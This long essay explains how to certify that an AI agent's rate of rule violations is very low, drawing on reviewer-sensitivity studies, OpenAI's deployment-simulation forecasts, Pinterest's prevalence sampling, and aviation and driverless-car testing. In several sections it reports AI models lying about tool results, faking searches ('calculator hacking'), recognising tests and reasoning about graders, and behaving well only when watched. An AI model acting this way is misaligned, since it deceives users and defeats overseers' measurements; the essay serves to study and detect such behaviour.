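People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers during this work, in which about 1% of all the cases they read showed cancer. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%.

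The radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment, which may explain some of the difference. But laboratory studies have found the same pattern. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the first of these studies, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Evans and colleagues explain that people who rarely see a target stop searching sooner and become less willing to report an ambiguous one.

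The office agent's reviewers would see a violation about once in 10,000 tasks if the agent were at the target rate. These experiments used images and much more common targets, so we can't use them to estimate how many leaks the reviewers would miss. But they suggest that a practice test full of leaks would overstate how many leaks reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers catch 88% of leaks in the practice test and 70% in the real review. The company would plan for 34,000 labels, and an agent at the target rate would pass 9% of the time.

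*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. Only bursts of common targets with feedback helped, and they also caused more false alarms. That could be acceptable for the office agent, because checking its false alarms takes little effort.

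### Checking the false alarms

If reviewers wrongly report 1 harmless rollout in 1,000, they will raise about 30 false alarms in 29,956 labels, ten times the three violations expected from an agent at the target rate. If every report counted as a violation, even an agent that never leaked would almost certainly fail.

The company could allow for the expected false alarms, as health officials do. In *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, a region can meet a target of 1% for a tapeworm infection if fewer than 15 of 500 people test positive. Similarly, the company could allow the office agent up to 23 reports. An agent that leaked at the target rate would then pass about 4% of the time, but one that never leaked would pass only 11% of the time. If the true false-alarm rate were 8 in 10,000 instead of 10, an agent at the target rate would pass 26%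 of the time.

Rechecking the reports works much better. Three more people can read all 30 in seven and a half hours for $375, but they have to be accurate. If they wrongly upheld 1 false alarm in 100, an agent that never leaked would still fail 26% of the time. If they wrongly dismissed 1 real leak in 20, overall sensitivity would fall from 70% to 66.5%.

Leaks that reviewers overlooked are among the nearly 30,000 rollouts they marked as clean, so finding them means repeating the whole 2,500-hour review. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which tested an AI tool that looks for mistakes in published AI papers, shows the same difference between checking reported mistakes and finding missed ones. Researchers checked all 316 of the tool's reports on 60 papers and confirmed 263. To measure what the tool missed, they planted 90 mistakes, and it found 60% of them.

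### Second readers and majority votes

When rollouts are easy to generate, it is better to collect more of them and have one person read each than to have two people read each. If two readers each catch 70% of violations, and their misses are independent, together they catch 91%. Certifying the agent then takes about 32,900 rollouts, or 65,800 labels, compared with 42,800 labels when each rollout has one reader. Double reading takes more labels whatever share of violations each reader catches, because the second reader catches some of the same violations as the first.

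Majority votes are even worse, because the other readers can outvote one who notices a subtle leak. With three independent readers, a majority vote raises a sensitivity of 70% only to 78%, and it lowers a sensitivity of 40% to 35%. If the company uses several readers, it should recheck any rollout that at least one of them reports, and show that reader's reasons to the people rechecking it.

In practice, readers' mistakes are not independent. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had about 5.5 ratings on average, and the majority was right 80.6% of the time. If the raters' mistakes had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time.

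Majority votes helped even less with some kinds of deception. In Xu, Dahmani and colleagues' *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people recruited online judged transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a test of whether an agent is secretly sabotaging its task. Individuals were right 43.8% of the time, and majority votes were right 42.2% of the time. On a second deception test, Web of Lies, both were right 73.3% of the time.

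The company also needs enough different reviewers. Suppose half of all qualified reviewers consistently overlook a certain kind of leak. If the company picks three at random, there is a 1-in-8 chance that all of them overlook it, however many rollouts they read. With five, the chance is 1 in 32. Pandita, Welty and colleagues measured a similar effect in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), using simulations based on ratings of toxic comments. They needed 500 ratings to detect a difference in accuracy between two models when they ignored that the same people rated whole batches of comments, and 2,500 when they accounted for it.

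### Violations that no reviewer recognises

Sensitivity is an average over kinds of violation, and for some kinds it may be zero. Suppose a company tests a coding agent that must not introduce security flaws, and its reviewers recognise 90% of obvious flaws but no subtle ones hidden in long code. A million clean labels would show that obvious flaws occur in fewer than about 1 in 300,000 rollouts, but would put no limit on the rate of subtle flaws, which could occur in 1 in 10.

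Reviewers may not realise what they are missing. In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that passed the automatic checks, and sometimes visibly failed them. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the defects that passed the checks, while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

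AI reviewers can also miss the same errors as each other. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

Reviewers can recognise more violations if the company gives them more evidence. A reviewer who reads only the office agent's outgoing message can't tell whether a figure in it came from a confidential file, but can check if given the source files and a list of who may see them. For code, the company can also provide security tests. If no reviewer could recognise some kinds of violation even with this material, the certificate should exclude those kinds.

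### Rules that people interpret differently

Reviewers may also disagree about what the rule means. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team independently labelled 90 items, using ordered decision rules and worked examples. They agreed on 41% to 44% of the labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.17.

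Suppose the office agent writes a borderline message in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and 30% of qualified reviewers would call it a disclosure. With one reviewer per rollout, 29,956 labels would include about nine reports of a disclosure. More labels can't settle which definition of a violation is right. If the majority opinion decides, none of these messages is a violation, but if one reasonable objection is enough, the agent's violation rate is ten times the target.

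Researchers who compare models on such questions often need many ratings per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated one model whose answers matched people's ratings and another whose answers were slightly distorted. Five to ten ratings per item were not enough to tell the two apart reliably. With 1,000 items, a comparison of average error needed at least 25 ratings per item. When the comparison instead counted the items on which each model came closer to people's ratings, adding items helped more than adding ratings. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found that rating n documents once each gave more stable results than rating half as many twice.

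If several reviewers rated each rollout for a certificate, most of their ratings would go to rollouts that nobody would report. The company can avoid this by defining a violation as a rollout that at least half of qualified reviewers would report, and picking one reviewer at random for each rollout. That reviewer has at least a 50% chance of reporting a violation, so s is at least 50% by definition, and about 59,900 rollouts without a report are enough. When a reviewer does report a rollout, a larger panel can vote on it. However, a leak that most reviewers would overlook no longer counts as a violation.

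### Seeding the queue with known violations

The company can measure sensitivity by mixing known violations into the review queue without telling the reviewers which ones they are. Evans and colleagues suggest a similar routine audit for breast screening.

Suppose the company seeds 200 leaks and reviewers catch 140, or 70%. The true sensitivity could be lower, so the company needs a lower bound on it. With a 1% risk of error, that bound is about 62%. This leaves 4 percentage points of the usual 5% risk for the violation rate, and the test takes about 52,000 labels on ordinary rollouts. If the company knew the sensitivity was exactly 70%, it would need 42,800. Seeding more leaks would narrow this gap. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* calculates that measuring a sensitivity of 70% to within 5 percentage points takes 353 known positives, and measuring it to within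 1 point takes 8,230.

With 200 seeds in 52,000 rollouts, reviewers would see a planted leak about once in every 260 tasks, which could make them more alert. The measured sensitivity would still apply to this review if the seeds were spread evenly through it, but it would not apply to a later review without seeds. Seeding may not be the best way to improve detection, though. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

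The main weakness of seeding is that planted leaks may be easier to spot than real ones. If reviewers caught 70% of the seeds but only 35% of real leaks, an agent at the target rate would pass the 52,000-label test about 16% of the time. Litvak says nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. Evans and colleagues used real cancers, including some that radiologists had missed on earlier mammograms even though they were visible. A company could similarly use real leaks that an earlier review missed.

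Real leaks from the past can be used to test reviewers only if somebody eventually noticed them. Planted leaks can include kinds that no reviewer has ever recognised, because the person who planted them knows where they are. They can therefore reveal kinds of leak that reviewers miss, but only if somebody thinks to plant those kinds.

### Help from an AI model

An AI assistant can make reviewers faster and more accurate, but it can also lead them to repeat its mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related items. Groups of three people without help were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%, but they often made different mistakes. On one set of tasks for household robots, the groups refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that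 the groups accepted.

People corrected fewer of Sonnet's mistakes when they saw three possible answers from it, with reasons. On items that Sonnet got wrong, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. They recognised 81.2% of detailed unsafe robot plans, compared with 89.7% without help and 84.9% with another form of help, which split the task into smaller questions. The study may not have assigned people to these conditions at random, so differences between the groups could explain part of the change. If the office agent's reviewers lost as much sensitivity as those who saw Sonnet's answers, the company would need about 10% more labels.

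Xu and colleagues gave people two possible answers on questions where the AI model was unsure. Overall accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but it did not improve significantly on questions the model got wrong. This is a particular problem if developers have already used the model to remove every leak it recognises, because the remaining leaks are the ones it misses, and a reviewer who trusts the model will tend to miss them too.

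AI assistance can work better when it shows reviewers evidence instead of a verdict. Jain and colleagues found that people relied too much on an AI fact-checker that displayed its conclusion and confidence, but not on one that showed only search results and quotations. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked debt-collection cases with an assistant that cited the relevant documents. They made 47% to 62% fewer errors on three of the legal requirements and worked 24% to 34% faster, with no evidence that they missed more problems.

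The office agent's assistant could similarly show where each fact in a message came from and who may see it. If this cut reading time by 24%, the company would save time overall as long as sensitivity fell by less than 24% of its original value. The company would have to measure sensitivity throughout the review, because the effect of help can change with practice. As Jain and colleagues' raters gained experience, showing them evidence stopped helping, and showing them the AI's conclusions made them less accurate.

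## Rates measured on deployed AI systems and platforms

Reviewers can judge only the rollouts the company gives them, so a certificate covers real use only if those rollouts resemble it. A company that already runs a large service can draw realistic situations from its records of past use. AI developers replay such records to forecast how a new model will behave, and online platforms sample them to measure how often users see forbidden content. Both methods can estimate rates from very large samples, but nearly all the labels come from AI models rather than people.

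### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called *deployment simulation*, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They randomly sample messages that users sent to the current model, along with the conversation before each message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader model judges whether each reply falls into a given category of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in that way after release. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real conversations, and the developers compare the two rates.

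They applied the method to models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 of these were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. The 20 categories ranged from hateful content to lying about what a tool had returned. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so these rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

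A replay stops after one reply, so it can't show how users would respond to the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The outcomes therefore couldn't influence either set, but the improved forecasts came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding whether to release the model.

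### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. For GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the rate in real use. The table shows six of the 20 in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Forecast wrong by a factor of |
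|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The forecasts usually predicted correctly whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Over three releases, the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the simulation got the direction right in 12. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had previously led models to misbehave, got 7 right. Only four of the 13 changes came with GPT-5.4, the one model whose forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcomes, and the simulation got all four right. When Williams and colleagues included smaller changes, the simulation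 was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

The simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rate of misbehavior better than the simple guess that it would equal GPT-5.2's in 11 of the 20 categories, but it did not do better on average (p = 0.66). It did beat the usual test on average (p = 0.047), but this figure includes corrections the team made after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat it as confirmation.

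The largest error was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall sharply, but it more than tripled. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay and the real service, such as how tools behaved. To find these, they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, where any mismatch with its real rate had to come from the replay. With a perfect copy of the real service, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

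For a company with a target of 1 in 10,000, the worst forecasts are those that wrongly fall below it. Six of the 20 forecasts were below 10 per 100,000, but two of those six behaviours exceeded the target. Calculator hacking occurred at a rate of 1 in 2,800 and sexual content involving minors at 1 in 8,100. An upper confidence bound accounts only for chance in the sampling, which can't explain the calculator error. If that forecast came from about 200,000 replies, it reflected about three cases, and the exact 95% upper bound would be 3.9 per 100,000, a ninth of the real rate.

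### Labels from an AI grader

GPT-5 Thinking supplied all the labels. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, the public reports that accompany its models, and they do not report how often the graders agree with people. At five minutes each, human review of the 1.3 million conversations would take about 60 reviewer-years.

Accurate forecasts are not evidence that the labels are accurate, because the same graders label the replayed replies and the real ones. Suppose a model produces some kind of forbidden content 40 times in 100,000 replies, and the grader recognises a tenth of it. The forecast and the measured rate after release would both be 4 per 100,000, so the forecast would look perfect. False alarms would also raise both rates equally. If a grader wrongly flagged 4 or 5 harmless replies in 100,000 as extremist, a model that never produced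 extremist content would appear to produce it about as often as GPT-5.4 did.

For categories such as fabricated facts, the grader also reads the model's written reasoning, which may show that the model knows a statement is untrue. If later models' reasoning stopped showing this, the forecast and the measured rate would both fall, and comparing them would not reveal the missed cases.

Replaying last month's office tasks makes the test realistic, but the company would still need 29,956 clean human labels to certify the system.

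### The rarest behaviour a replay can show

OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviours that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies has a 37% chance of containing no cases, and it takes about 600,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If 200,000 correctly labelled replies contained no cases, the 95% upper bound on the behaviour's rate would be 1 in 67,000. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of one million.

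Williams and colleagues ran an automated audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 to look for kinds of failure that nobody had thought of, and found none. They had assumed in advance that at most ten such kinds existed and that the audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. A kind that occurred in 1 in 35,000 conversations would appear about 20 times on average, and would have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With ten such kinds, the chance of missing at least one is at most about 5%, so under these assumptions every new kind is rarer than 1 in 35,000 conversations, with 95% confidence.

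The weak point is the assumption that the audit detects everything that appears ten times. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misbehaviour the team knew of in this period, and the audit would have found it in a simulation of GPT-5.1. Even if it had been chosen at random from all new kinds, one success in one attempt would show with 95% confidence only that the audit catches at least 5% of them.

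In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) argues that some unknown failures inevitably appear only once a model meets the full range of real use, and describes a way to find them from how users respond. Failures that users don't notice, such as a leak to a recipient who keeps quiet, would leave little trace in those responses.

### Agents that act through tools

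Replaying the office agent's tasks is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent reads mailboxes and sends messages. If the company let an untested agent act on live mail, the agent could cause real leaks of the kind the test is meant to count. The mailboxes will also have changed since the original task.

For coding agents, Williams and colleagues used another AI model to simulate the tools. They replayed the final part of about 120,000 runs by agents that OpenAI staff had used. The simulating model could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. They showed a GPT-5.4-based judge one real and one simulated ending and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all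 of them, which is about what guessing would give.

A judge's failure to tell the simulation from real use doesn't guarantee that violations are equally common in both. GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates in the simulation were close to its rates in real use, which is more direct evidence. For the office agent, small errors in the simulation could matter a great deal. A realistic-looking staff directory that listed a former employee as a current one could create a leak or hide one.

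### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside testers can't replay ChatGPT's private records, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public dataset, WildChat, in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 by people who received free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to share their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer models write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, and compared the rates of misbehaviour in the new replies with those in real use.

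The predictions were right to within a factor of 11 in 95% of cases. For the three models in Williams and colleagues' comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Predictions of which of two models would do better were right 64% of the time with WildChat, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning. Withholding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned actions from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

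The WildChat conversations are short and rarely involve tools. About two-thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. In six categories that Sheahan and Carroll considered closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. Someone testing an office agent would therefore learn little from this collection.

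Even for ordinary chat, WildChat is too coarse to test a strict target. If the true violation rate could be eleven times the measured one, a tester with a target of 1 in 10,000 would need a measured rate below 1 in 110,000, and a single violation in 100,000 conversations would exceed that.

### How an online platform measures forbidden content

Online platforms face a similar problem with the content their users post. Pinterest, an image-sharing service, measures *prevalence*, the share of all views that go to content breaking a given policy, so an image with a million views counts a million times as much as an image with one.

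Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, draw a random sample every day in which riskier and more widely seen images are more likely to appear. In the simplest version, an image's chance of selection is proportional to its views times a risk score from a safety model. Of two images with the same number of views, one with a score of 0.9 is nine times as likely to be in the sample as one with a score of 0.1. The estimate then removes this distortion:

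prevalence = Σ (C × V ÷ q) ÷ Σ (C ÷ q),

where the sums run over the sampled images, C is an image's number of views, V is 1 if it breaks the policy and 0 if not, and q is its chance of selection in each draw. A poor risk score makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it in large samples.

For three policies, samples chosen this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day per policy, Pinterest can reliably detect changes of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence. The measurements matched confirmed user reports only weakly, which suggests a company can't judge its agent's violation rate from the number of complaints.

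Pinterest uses an AI model to label each day's sample, at about 5% of the cost of human review. The model must do well enough on examples labelled by policy experts before Pinterest uses it for a policy, and people then check a random part of each day's sample. On expert-labelled examples, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers'. Dobi and colleagues describe the Rogan-Gladen correction, which adjusts the measured rate for the model's labelling errors, but they prefer to report the uncorrected rate and monitor the error rates separately.

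This works well for following a trend, but not for showing that violations are very rare. The labeller's false alarms would keep the measured prevalence above zero even if violations disappeared. A sample with no recorded violations would give an interval of zero width, as it does with the textbook formula. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, even an effective sample of 100,000 labels gives an interval of plus or minus 62% of the estimate.

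Violations with low risk scores also cause difficulty, because each one sampled receives a very large weight. Dobi and colleagues' simulation, in which the weighted samples gave narrower intervals, hardly tests this, because only about one in 350,000 of its violations would score below 0.1.

In *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, Leipus (2026) simulated a similar system with human reviewers. Reviewer accuracy affected the estimate's uncertainty much more than the true prevalence did. One design, which sent reviewers 95% of the flagged items and 20% of the rest, was more accurate than a random sample of 10%. But its reviewers read at least twice as many items, so the result doesn't show that targeting reduces the number of labels needed. Leipus also points out that targeting only redistributes a fixed amount of review, and that reviewers may still see only a few violations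 when prevalence is very low.

### Published tests with no failures

Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence figures confidential. AI developers publish more about their tests, and sometimes report that a model never failed. In such cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If a developer reported no failures in 2,800 rollouts, for example, the failure rate on that test could still be as high as 1 in 930 at 95% confidence, or 1 in 470 if the grader recognised only half of all failures.

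Williams and colleagues counted how often GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that someone was testing its alignment. It never did so in about 3,000 runs of the programming test SWE-Bench, about 1,000 answers to AIME mathematics problems, 809 runs of a private coding test, or 360 answers to private research questions. The upper bounds on the rate are about 1 in 1,000, 1 in 330, 1 in 270 and 1 in 120, respectively. In real conversations, it happened about once in 5,600. At that rate, the four tests together would show no cases about 40% of the time.

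A model can show no violations on a test with deliberately difficult prompts and still break the rules in real use. OpenAI's usual test recorded no extremist content from any of the four models, yet all four produced some in real use, and GPT-5.4 did so about six times as often as GPT-5.2. The test also recorded no help with non-violent crimes from GPT-5.4. In real use, the model gave such help about once in 8,800 replies, which is more often than the office agent's target allows. When the team used the test results to predict that rate, the prediction was 16 times too low.

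OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in a revision made six days after publication, states that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It says readers should consider that absence alongside the remaining failures, the limits of monitoring, and the evidence that the model recognises when it is being tested.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell tests from real use could behave well only in tests. To see how easily GPT-5.2 could tell, Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of it complete conversations and runs, and asked whether each was real use or a test. They also had a monitor check whether the model's reasoning, unprompted, explicitly stated that it was in an alignment test or included *metagaming*, meaning any reasoning about how others would oversee or grade its work.

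| Source of the runs | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning shows metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Ordinary skill tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

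The copy identified nearly every handmade test, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. It also classified about one real conversation in 20 as a test, typically because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. It could barely distinguish replayed conversations from real ones.

The 26.8% in the table comes mostly from one of the 15 tests for scheming, which asked the model to work on a safety evaluation that it could sabotage. That test supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 runs, and the model mentioned an alignment test in 44% of those runs. In eight of the other tests, with roughly 300 runs each, it never did. Recognising a test when asked is therefore much more common than showing any sign of thinking about it during the run, though a model may notice a test without writing that down.

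Suppose an agent never breaks the rule when it recognises a test, and breaks it in 1 of every 100 tasks otherwise. If it recognises 99% of handmade test tasks, its violation rate on them will be 1 in 10,000. If it mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, its violation rate on real tasks will be about 1 in 105. Labelling more handmade tasks would make the estimate of the first rate more precise, but would not help estimate the second.

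Replayed tasks largely remove this problem for a model like GPT-5.2, as long as the replay contains no clue that later models learn to spot. A simulated mailbox with no new messages since the previous month might be such a clue.

### When real use differs from the test

Failures can also appear because a new system makes new kinds of work possible. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff who tried a model built for long tasks encountered failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. The article recommends that tests match real use in both the mix and length of tasks.

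A longer run gives the agent more chances to break the rule. If an agent has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a violation at each step, it will break the rule in about 1 in 10,000 ten-step tasks and 1 in 1,000 hundred-step tasks. A certificate for ten-step tasks would be correct, but it would not cover the longer jobs that employees would soon give the agent as they learned to trust it.

Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under the same model than it changed between successive models. Some of this variation may come from updates to the model's standing instructions, and a model with updated instructions would count as a new policy for certification. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying the most recent conversations available, which reduces the mismatch between test conversations and actual use but can't account for how use will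 change in the next month.

Attackers can deliberately change the mix of inputs by repeating any message that makes the office agent leak. On a platform like Pinterest, people who post forbidden images can alter them to get a low risk score, which makes the measured prevalence noisier. If the altered images also fool the labeller, they are not counted.

According to Anthropic, when developers call a model safer than its predecessor, they mean it scored better on a particular set of tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three sources of evidence: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke failures.

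A company can allow for part of the gap by testing against a stricter target. If it assumes that the violation rate in real use is at most R times the rate in the replay, it must show that the replay rate is below ε/R, which takes R times as many clean labels. The table uses errors from the OpenAI experiments as examples of R.

| Assumed limit R | Where a gap of this size occurred | Clean labels for 1 in 10,000 in real use | Reviewer-years |
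|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No gap | 29,956 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | Median forecast error | 45,000 | 2.1 |
| 2.5 | Largest error for GPT-5.4 if the replay had matched the real service | 75,000 | 3.5 |
| 11 | Limit for 95% of WildChat predictions | 330,000 | 15 |
| 21 | Calculator hacking | 629,000 | 29 |

These gaps come from chatbots and from one developer's graders, so they are only a rough guide to an office agent. No number of labels on replayed tasks can show that the chosen R is large enough. The company can check R only by sampling real tasks after release. Another 29,956 clean labels on those tasks would directly bound the rate in real use, as long as the agent and its use stay the same.

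## What cars and aircraft software show about testing for rare failures

Much of the current evidence on the safety of driverless cars comes from counting crashes after release. The worst crashes are too rare to count before then. Aircraft software engineers faced the same problem decades earlier, with far stricter targets, and testing never solved it.

### A billion hours without a failure

The best-known requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this isn't excessive. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that only just met the requirement would still have about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

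A computer exactly at the limit would run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, on average before failing once. By the rule of three, it takes about 342,000 years without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a computer meets the requirement. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, Butler and Finelli used a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. At that limit, the average wait for a failure is 1.14 million years with one computer and 114,000 years with ten, and they thought few projects could afford to test more than ten.

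Littlewood and Strigini asked what a clean record says about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the software and sees it run for T hours without a failure, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

T ÷ (T + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another billion is one in a million. Even odds of another billion take a billion clean hours.

Faster testing helps only some systems. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so a test at normal speed takes as long as the flying it represents. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 16 days. The office agent is closer to the second system, because a company can run thousands of its tasks at once. But Butler and Finelli add that someone must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing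 it. For the office agent, this check is the five minutes of reading.

### Extrapolation and spare copies

Engineers hoped to avoid the wait by extrapolating from the bugs they had already fixed. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the aircraft target, and the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Testing finds frequent faults first, so the ones that remain are rare. In some large systems, according to Littlewood and Strigini, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which the trend wouldn't reflect until the program failed again.

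Redundancy was another hope, but programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs. If three teams write the same program, the computer takes a majority vote, and each version fails independently on one input in a million, two versions fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested whether failures are independent by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and found far more joint failures than independence would allow. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every programmer.

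Testing two versions long enough to confirm that they fail independently is as impractical as the test it was meant to replace. If they fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing has a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Confirming that the office agent and its outgoing filter fail independently is difficult for the same reason.

### Miles on the road

Cars have a less extreme target, because human drivers set the standard. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is as low or lower. All the figures below are for 95% confidence.

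| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles with no such event, to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to measure a rate like the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

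A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone.

Ten years later, the largest fleet, Waymo's, has driven more miles than any figure in the injury and crash columns. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities, and by the end of June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. In five of those areas, Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95% less frequent.

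Outside sources report similar results. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found that the robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars. The second comparison matters because drivers in general include many with old cars that lack modern safety equipment.

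More miles also let researchers compare crashes in more detail. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two studies of the same fleet. Researchers could compare overall crash rates after 7.1 million miles, and eleven types of crash separately after 56.7 million.

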